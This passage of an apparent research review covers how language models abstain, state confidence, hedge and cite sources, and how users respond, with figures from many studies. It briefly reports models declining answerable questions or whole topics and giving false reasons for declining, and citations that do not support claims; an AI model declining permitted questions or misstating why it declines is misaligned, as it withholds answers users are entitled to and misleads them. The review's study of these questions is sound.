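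These results show that the models could have answered more questions correctly than their abstentions suggested, though declining may still have been sensible. Under the rule above, a model with a 66% chance of being right should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and decline if it is 0.75. The researchers' stronger evidence of a problem is that the models gave the wrong reason for declining, since a user who is told that a question has no answer may stop looking for one.

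Models may also learn to decline whole topics, regardless of how likely they are to answer a particular question correctly. If the model in the earlier example about well-known and obscure facts declined every obscure question, it would lose 82 right answers for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. Declining them all is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A model that could identify the doubtful answers within the topic would lose far fewer right ones.

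The wording of a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that answer from search results, in conversations where an earlier turn had stated a claim. When the search results were neutral, a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 percentage points for Google's open model Gemma, compared with no such statement. When a user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 41.3 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Nvidia's Nemotron hardly ever abstained under any wording.

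Abstentions may have risen after an insistent user because of how the researchers counted them, rather than because the models were less willing to answer. The user asked the models to confirm the claim, and the researchers counted a reply that the model couldn't do so as an abstention. The fall in abstentions after a confident assistant is more worrying, because a model that has already made a confident mistake could become less likely to admit doubt about it.

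Some questions cannot be answered, for instance because nobody knows the answer or because the question rests on a false assumption. A model should then decline or point out the problem, however confident it is in a possible answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on such questions and found that models trained to reason often failed to abstain. This is consistent with what Damani and colleagues found about rewarding only right answers. A model trained only on questions that have right answers gets no practice in recognising unanswerable ones.

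### How users react when a model declines

Nahar and colleagues asked 599 Americans to read a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. In one group, half of the responses were right and half were wrong. In the other groups, the chatbot declined to answer either two or four questions, and half of its remaining answers were right and half were wrong. Some participants saw only a statement that the chatbot was unable to answer. Others also saw a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

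Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with abstentions that gave no reason. On a scale from 1 to 5, the published averages imply satisfaction ratings of about 3.8 for right answers and 3.0 for wrong ones, while abstentions without a reason got 1.2. Participants did notice a difference in quality, and rated the wrong answers 0.8 points lower for accuracy than the right ones.

If developers trained a model to maximise ratings like these, it would learn never to decline. Even an answer certain to be wrong would earn 3.0 on average, well above any abstention. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is less harmful in this respect, because such an answer scores no better than "I don't know".

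Giving a reason helped when abstentions were rare. It raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9 when the chatbot declined two questions, but only from 1.2 to 1.4 when it declined four, an increase that could be due to chance. A few explained abstentions lowered overall satisfaction only slightly. Across all 18 responses, it averaged 3.21 among people whose chatbot declined twice and gave reasons, compared with 3.38 among those whose chatbot always answered. Another possible improvement is to steer people towards something else. The survey *Know Your Limits* describes an experiment by Wester and colleagues in which people generally preferred systems that did this to systems that declined in other ways.

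Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a chatbot's other answers more when it sometimes declines to answer. People rated the accuracy of those answers about the same whether or not the chatbot ever declined. But they had no reason to rate them higher in this experiment, because the abstentions had replaced as many right answers as wrong ones, and half of the remaining answers were still wrong. If a model declined mainly when it was likely to be wrong, its other answers would be more accurate, and regular users might learn to trust them more.

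Participants in the experiment also had no reason to fear a wrong answer, because they didn't have to use the information. Someone choosing a medicine or filing a tax return might appreciate an abstention more. Each participant rated only one chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how many users would leave a cautious model for a more confident one. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to chatbots that declined. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they may be the users who most need a model to abstain.

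A model could give its best answer with a low probability attached instead of declining to answer. Users would then get the correct answers they miss when a model declines, but they would be protected from the wrong ones only if they took the low probability seriously.

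## How people respond to a model's stated confidence

People follow a model's answers more when it sounds sure and less when it sounds doubtful. This helps them only if the model is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. The form of the message may also affect how people respond.

A percentage such as 85% is the most exact way to state confidence. A label such as "high confidence" is quicker to read but has no agreed range. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one study counted 75% as high confidence and another counted it as medium. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." puts the doubt in the answer, where users are unlikely to miss it. Highlighting marks the doubtful words or steps, so it can also show users what to check.

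### Labels that help and labels that mislead

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a recommendation labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half were right. On eight puzzles the label was helpful, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. On seven it was misleading, with the reverse. The other five had medium confidence.

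Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those with misleading labels (0 to 4). The 20-point gain is large, since people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone.

Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels well calibrated, but by their standard those wrong answers would count as miscalibrated. The 20 points are therefore an estimate of the benefit of labels that never mislead, and the 2 points are an estimate for labels that always do, with real models somewhere in between.

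The researchers measured how often wrong advice misled people by comparing the odds of giving up a right first answer with the odds of keeping it. The result was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice. Treating these figures and the matching ones for right advice as simple ratios gives the approximate percentages below.

| Label on the advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice |
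|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 32% | 65% |
| Medium confidence | 7% | 41% |
| Low confidence | 12% | 14% |

High confidence led people to abandon about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. This figure leaves out people whose first answer was already wrong, so it is not the share of all wrong advice that people accepted. Each puzzle had the same confidence label for everyone, so some of the differences between labels may come from the puzzles. That could explain why wrong advice misled fewer people with a medium label than with a low one.

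The low label did more to put people off right advice than to protect them from wrong advice. This is a problem for accurate models, because most of their low-confidence answers are still right. In the earlier example about checking, 79% of the doubtful answers were right. Suppose users would get half of those questions right by themselves and react to labels as in the table. For every 100 doubtful answers, a low label instead of a high one would stop users from abandoning about 2 right answers of their own, but would also stop them from adopting about 20 right answers from the model. Users might react less strongly if they knew the model was accurate, but they can't learn from the word "low" that an answer is probably right, as they could from "79%".

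Participants also rated the advice's usefulness from 1 to 4, giving high-confidence advice an average of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The difference between helpful and misleading labels was much smaller (2.21 against 2.09), so a developer relying on ratings like these would have more incentive to make a model sound sure than to make its confidence informative.

### What people think "confidence" means

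A percentage helps only if users know what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues investigated this in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), using interviews, a survey and an experiment, all in the United States. Warren also led the fact-checking experiment described earlier. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot and so has an interest in how confidence displays affect users.

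In one interview study, all eight participants, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during their interview. Someone who thinks "85%" means the system has checked the answer has no reason to check it themselves, although about one in seven such answers would be wrong.

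Most of the eight people preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Some found percentages vague, since nothing showed how the system had calculated them. Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what a score represents and what it is based on, such as agreement among sources.

The survey covered 1,000 adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 42% said the same about role-play and games. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

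In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indication of how reliable it was. Others saw a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent label in a speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers varied confidence separately from correctness, so both right and wrong answers could appear with high or low confidence.

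On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Correct answers also got 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so stated confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Low confidence lowered the ratings of correct and incorrect answers by similar amounts. Even the low-confidence answers, some of them marked "30%", scored above the middle of the scale.

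The type of display also had little effect on trust. Labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a significant difference. Trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

The effect's disappearance is unsurprising, since people who know that an answer is wrong don't need a label to judge it. In ordinary use, people often never find out that an answer was wrong. Trust fell slightly more among people who had seen high confidence, by an average of 0.57 points, than among those who had seen low confidence, by 0.41. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors more harshly, although part of the larger fall may reflect higher trust at the start.

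All these results concern perceptions, because participants rated the chatbot but never had to decide whether to use its answer. They also each saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the confidence display was reliable.

### Hedging in the first person and in general terms

Hedges are harder to ignore than a number beside the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured how they affect decisions. In the study, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw answers without hedges. All participants could search the web.

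| Answers people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group: no hedge on this answer | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group: hedge on this answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group: no hedge on this answer | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group: hedge on this answer | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

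Hedges seem to have raised discernment by about 5 points in the first-person group and 4 in the impersonal group, though these changes come from an exploratory analysis and may not be reliable. Consistent with this, the first-person group answered 72.8% of the questions correctly overall, significantly more than the 63.9% in the group without hedges.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges regardless of whether the answers were correct, so people couldn't have used them to identify wrong answers. The gain probably came from extra checking. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also showed better discernment on unhedged answers than the group that saw no hedges, perhaps because seeing a few hedges made them more careful in general. People who had no AI answers did slightly better still, answering 74.2% correctly,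 though the AI was right only half the time.

The evidence that first-person wording works better is weak. The impersonal group got 67.9% right, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups that saw AI answers. Agreement with the AI's answer fell by about 14 points when people saw an impersonal hedge, compared with 6 points for a first-person hedge. The clearest difference was in willingness to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 after first-person hedges, 3.36 after impersonal ones and 3.25 without hedges. People in the first-person group more often attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, while those in the impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question.

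### Small changes in wording, and other languages

Phrases that look similar can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase.

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
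| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on answers marked "pretty confident" far more often than on those marked "pretty sure", though a developer might treat the two phrases as equivalent. A model that chose between them at random would change its users' behaviour even if its own confidence stayed the same.

The same hedge can also carry different weight in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, first asked three models to answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to include a phrase expressing confidence or doubt in each answer. The models roughly followed each language's norms for expressing certainty. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed only weak certainty. In Mandarin, 80% expressed strong certainty, compared with 42% in English.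 When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

The researchers then showed bilingual speakers hard geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging in Japanese protected them less than one might expect.

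Ignoring a Japanese hedge may be sensible if speakers often hedge out of habit, because the phrase is then weaker evidence of how sure they are. But it means developers can't assume that a tested English phrase will work equally well in translation. Leaving hedges out also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on answers that expressed certainty.

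Participants saw only the beginning of each answer, so such experiments measure how strongly wording affects reliance. They do not measure whether wording helps people reject errors, which also requires the wording to reflect the model's chance of being right.

### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally don't see. The 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions, most with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

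The researchers call the difference between people's calibration error and the models' own, mentioned earlier, the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, because people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. (A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
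| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence was a much better guide. When the explanations included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to match that confidence, the gap between people and models in distinguishing right from wrong answers narrowed by about a third to two thirds. People's estimates for GPT-4o became better calibrated than its own confidence, which was somewhat too low.

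The researchers simulated the matching by showing participants all three wordings regardless of the model's confidence, then analysing only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between the three levels to get the best results from the same data, which probably made the improvement look larger than it would be with new questions. But for GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

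The researchers also compared long explanations, short explanations and bare statements of the answer and confidence, which for GPT-3.5 were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. People believed longer answers more, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations (discrimination of 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57). A long explanation could therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at its beginning.

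Matched wording improved people's estimates but not their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell which answers were doubtful, but most didn't know enough to find better ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges, people could search the web to check answers they doubted.

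### Scores for steps and highlighted words

Some claims in an answer can be much more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing which parts are doubtful works better than a single score. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four. They saw no confidence information, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. They could also use links and a web search beside every answer.

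| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Scores for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

No display significantly improved accuracy. Highlighting made people follow both right and wrong answers about 6 points more often, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, similar highlighting had made people follow both right and wrong advice less often. Highlighting may reassure people when most of an answer is unmarked and alarm them when much of it is red.

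The single score apparently reduced discernment by nearly 10 points, but this could be due to chance. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select scores for their quality. Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so a bar that shows little uncertainty may give people an extra reason to accept a mistake.

People who saw scores for each argument checked less often. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without confidence information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They searched on about 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right, while people without confidence information showed no significant difference. Fewer, better-targeted checks would be an improvement if they caught as many errors, and accuracy was about the same in both groups. However, the diagram also showed arguments for and against the answer, so the scores may not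 have caused these differences.

Highlighting might work better on facts that users can look up. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested it on a chatbot's answers about cars, in which some measurements were wrong and highlighted as low confidence. A shopper who sees a highlighted figure for cargo space knows what to check. Kim and colleagues count this experiment among those that support showing uncertainty, particularly when the estimates are well calibrated.

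### Which forms improved discernment

The best evidence is for matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, which improved people's judgements of all three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. The labels in the logic puzzles also helped when they were higher on right advice, but only a test with a real model's labels could show how much of that benefit remains when the labels contain ordinary mistakes. First-person hedges probably also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, by prompting them to check.

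The low-confidence displays that Warren and colleagues tested mainly lowered trust in right and wrong answers alike, as did the highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested. Percentages have an advantage in principle, because they can show that a doubtful answer is still likely to be right, but these experiments don't show that people use them better than labels or words. None of the experiments compared all three forms with equally informative confidence estimates, so a form may have seemed to work badly only because the estimates it displayed were poor.

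## Citations and whether people check them

A confidence score can show that an answer is doubtful, but not where the mistake is. A citation gives the user a page to compare with the answer. Chatbots and AI search tools usually present citations as numbered links after a sentence or as a list at the end of the answer.

Citations let users check a claim by opening the source. They can also make an answer seem more authoritative to people who never open the source, much as a fluent explanation does. And they may constrain the model, if it has to find documents before it answers and keep to what they say. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents, adds them to the user's question and has the model write its answer from them. But a system can also write the answer first and look for matching links afterwards, and those links don't keep the model to the evidence.

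Checking citations should help users tell right answers from wrong ones. When citations give answers authority they haven't earned, users accept more answers, both right and wrong. If requiring citations works as a constraint on the model, its answers would be more accurate even if nobody opened a link.

### Right and wrong answers with real sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how sources change which answers people accept. They asked 308 American adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", an invented AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. The response was a single sentence, either alone or with an explanation, three links or both. Participants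 saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but not search the web themselves, and they never learned which answers were right.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
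| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the questions were misleading. The researchers tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible than the right one. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the levels. Adding sources raised discernment by 16.2 points when there was no explanation and by 7.6 points when there was one. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, whereas explanations made them agree more with both.

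The best display depends on how often the model is right. When half the model's answers were wrong, people got 52.6% of the questions right with sources only and 51.5% with both. If they behaved the same way with a more accurate model, they would do better with both once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. If the model was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of the questions right with both and 69% with sources only.

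Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in each of the four answers that had sources. The next table combines answers with and without explanations.

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Sources offered, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 points |
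| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 18.7 points |

People opened sources for about a quarter of the answers that had them, but those answers account for a little over half of the gain in discernment. The improvement where nobody opened a link could be due to chance. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They didn't check more wrong answers than right ones, opening sources for 154 wrong answers and 164 right ones.

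Even after opening a source, people agreed with 63% of the wrong answers. That is high given that the researchers found the sources were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. But a relevant page can be long, and the reader still has to find the passage that settles the question. Many links on the web are worse than these, so the experiment shows the effect of good sources rather than typical ones.

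Sources also seemed to give answers authority they hadn't earned. When a wrong answer had no explanation, people rated how well it was justified at 2.81 out of 7 without sources and 3.90 with them, although they opened a source for only 28% of the answers that had them. In comments, 29 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking sources, which is a poor rule if a system attaches links to right and wrong answers alike.

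People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed with 69.7% of such answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One such answer, about Brazil, was "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil about 213 million of South America's 430 million people, which is roughly half. Only three of the 12 wrong answers had contradictory explanations, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

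### Citations that have nothing to do with the answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested authority more directly by attaching irrelevant links to some answers. Their 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a Google search for the answer's text, while others saw links taken at random from answers to other people's questions.

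Citations raised trust even when they were random, although valid ones raised it more. The evidence on whether more citations raise trust further is mixed. Five citations raised it no more than one did, but *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports other research in which more citations made answers more credible, whether or not they supported the claims.

Participants saw only a number in brackets until they moved the mouse over it, which revealed the link's address. Those who didn't could not have told a random citation from a valid one. The lower trust in random citations must come either from people who looked, who may also have trusted later answers less, or from chance differences between the groups.

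Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation as checking it, a much looser standard than reading the source. By that measure, people checked 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of 197 people checked at least one. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checked answers with random citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so the extra trust seems to disappear when people notice that a link is irrelevant. But people may also have checked the answers they already doubted, and with so few checks the comparison is imprecise.

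The researchers did not record whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether citations made people trust wrong answers in particular. It does show that a link can raise trust without providing any evidence. This is compatible with the gain in discernment that Kim and colleagues found, because their links led to relevant pages, which some participants read.

### How often citations support the claim

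Early chatbots often invented sources, and courts have punished lawyers who cited them. Newer systems mostly link to real sources, but these may not support the claims they are cited for.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, audited Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 health questions and used a trained classifier to compare the statements in the summaries with the pages they cited. The classifier rated 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could score as supported. It was stricter than human readers, and after correcting for this the researchers estimated that 56.7% were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their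 head, and the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Other audits have produced quite different figures.

- Of 4,649 real citations that three open models gave in answers to biomedical research questions, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it partly and 15.9% were to the wrong paper, according to *OpenBioRQ* (2026).
- About 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in a study by Wu and colleagues (2025), which *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes. Across seven models, between 50% and 90% of whole responses were not fully supported.
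- Only 11% of claims in AI Overviews lacked support in an audit of simpler, non-medical questions that Agnoli and colleagues cite.

These figures don't show whether citations are getting better or worse, because the audits differ in how hard the questions were and whether partial support counted. A whole response also fails more easily than a single statement, since one unsupported statement is enough to fail it. On difficult medical and scientific questions, though, users who open the citations are likely to find many that don't fully support the claim.

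A statement that its cited source doesn't support can still be true, because the model may have learned it in training. A user who opens the link and doesn't find the claim has therefore learned only that the link is no evidence for it. Conversely, *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which trains models to cite more accurately, warns that an accurately cited passage can itself be false. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a detection tool on pages cited by four AI search engines and found that about 16% of the sources appeared to be AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, but some may repeat the kinds of mistakes that users open a source to catch.

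Developers could do part of this checking before users see the answer. Agnoli and colleagues compared their classifier with human readers on 100 statements. The published figures imply that it flagged 46 as unsupported, that the readers agreed on 30 of those, and that it missed only three others they considered unsupported. A system could use a tool like this to remove or mark doubtful citations, but it would also flag many that readers would accept, and it would not establish that the sources were right.

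### Whether sources constrain the model

Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade summaries for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by doctors. The scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of supported statements in each summary, though answers with more support should be more accurate if a model keeps to good sources. Summaries without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

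The researchers suggest several explanations. The sources may be outdated or poor, the model may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or the system may write an answer and then find links to match. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The scoring may also explain part of the result. Of the points that summaries lost for accuracy, 89% were for leaving something out and 11% for stating something wrong. It is hard to judge what a summary omits from how well its statements are supported, so a user who checks every citation may still miss an omission.

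Research on a model's internal workings gives another reason to doubt that citations reflect a constraint. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a study by van Dort and Heuss (2026) of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

Frequent citing doesn't reliably identify the more accurate systems either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses about news and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. The comparison covered six models, too few to rule out a relationship between citing and accuracy. These results also don't show that retrieval is useless, since a model can't report this morning's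 news without some access to it. But users can't infer from a link that the model kept to what the source says.

### How often people open citations

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. The researchers counted only clicks on the first three cited sources and only the next page people visited, so the true rate of clicks on cited sources is probably somewhat higher than 1%.

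Clicks from ChatGPT were also rare. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many of the ChatGPT sessions probably involved no web search, so there were no sources to open. The ChatGPT rate was higher when people were browsing technical sites (13.6%) or academic ones (12.9%) around the same time, perhaps because they needed details or had more reason to check.

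Over the ten months, 74.4% of the American households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The American data help explain that figure. About a quarter of the households had clicked at least once, so a quarter of users could truthfully say that they click on links even if nearly all answers go unchecked.

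Readers clicked citations more often on a newspaper's own site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 Washington Post readers in late 2024. Some readers saw an AI answer above the usual search results, with links to up to five of the Post's articles. They opened a cited article directly after about 14% of their searches. These readers had come to the site to read articles, and Lee and colleagues point out that people may click for more detail as well as to verify the answer.

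Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't necessarily make them open the sources either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on about 12% of the references from ChatGPT, the highest rate for any of the nine, and were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but they had a reason to check that most users lack.

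In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source were 12.8 points more likely to answer correctly when the AI was wrong. If opening the source caused the whole difference, and people click equally often on right and wrong answers, even good sources would correct few errors at click rates this low.

| Share of answers for which people open a source | Mistakes avoided per 1,000 wrong answers |
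|---|---|
| 25%, as in the experiment | 32 |
| 5.4%, as in ChatGPT sessions | 7 |
| 1%, as with AI Overviews | 1 |

These figures are rough because the browsing records are over a year old and people may check more when a mistake would be serious. A very low rate of checking can also be sensible for trivial questions. But a developer that relies on citations to protect users is leaving them a task they rarely do.

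### Questioning the chatbot instead

Users can also check an answer by asking the chatbot about it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each a chatbot's answer followed by the user's next message. They came from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it.

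Of these answers, 31.9% invoked an authority, for example by mentioning "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% gave a web address. Software detected the mentions of authority, and a small manual check found that about two thirds of the answers it flagged were correct. Adjusting for the false alarms lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the share that gave an address. Some of this gap probably exists because the logs left out links, perhaps many, that users saw. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search tool that normally lists its sources, contained a web address.

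Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. Checking meant asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", and challenging meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. This is far above the click rates, but the figures aren't comparable, because the logs leave out answers that got no reply. The logs also don't record clicks or searches elsewhere, so someone who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and moved on would count as having accepted it without checking. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so it's unknown whether users questioned the incorrect ones.

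Hedges were only weakly related to what users did next. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher after hedged answers than after similar answers without a hedge, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. The logs would not include extra web searches like those people reported after first-person hedges in Kim's earlier experiment, so hedges may prompt more checking than these figures reflect.

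Refusals were more strongly related to the two ratios, which were 83% and 109% higher after a refusal. When people were looking for information, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was nearly three times as high after a refusal. Many of these users may have been objecting to the lack of an answer rather than doubting a claim.

Users also checked and challenged answers with a web address more often than those without one. The links may have given users something to dispute, or already sceptical users may have been more likely to ask for links.

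## Whether users and models can make up for each other's errors

Users who know that a model overstates its confidence can adjust for it. If only 70% of the answers it marks as 90% certain are right, users can read 90% as 70%, and the poor calibration does them no harm. But this adjustment doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence.

### Correcting a miscalibrated model

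*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make such corrections in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their own. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Li and colleagues call the 70% version calibrated because its average confidence matched its accuracy, which is a looser standard than requiring, for example, that 80% of the answers marked 80% be right.

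Everyone did ten practice tasks, answered questions about their trust in the system and then did 30 more tasks without feedback. In the first experiment, the practice tasks had no feedback either. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident system noticed that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident system noticed that it was underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the system's confidence was about right.

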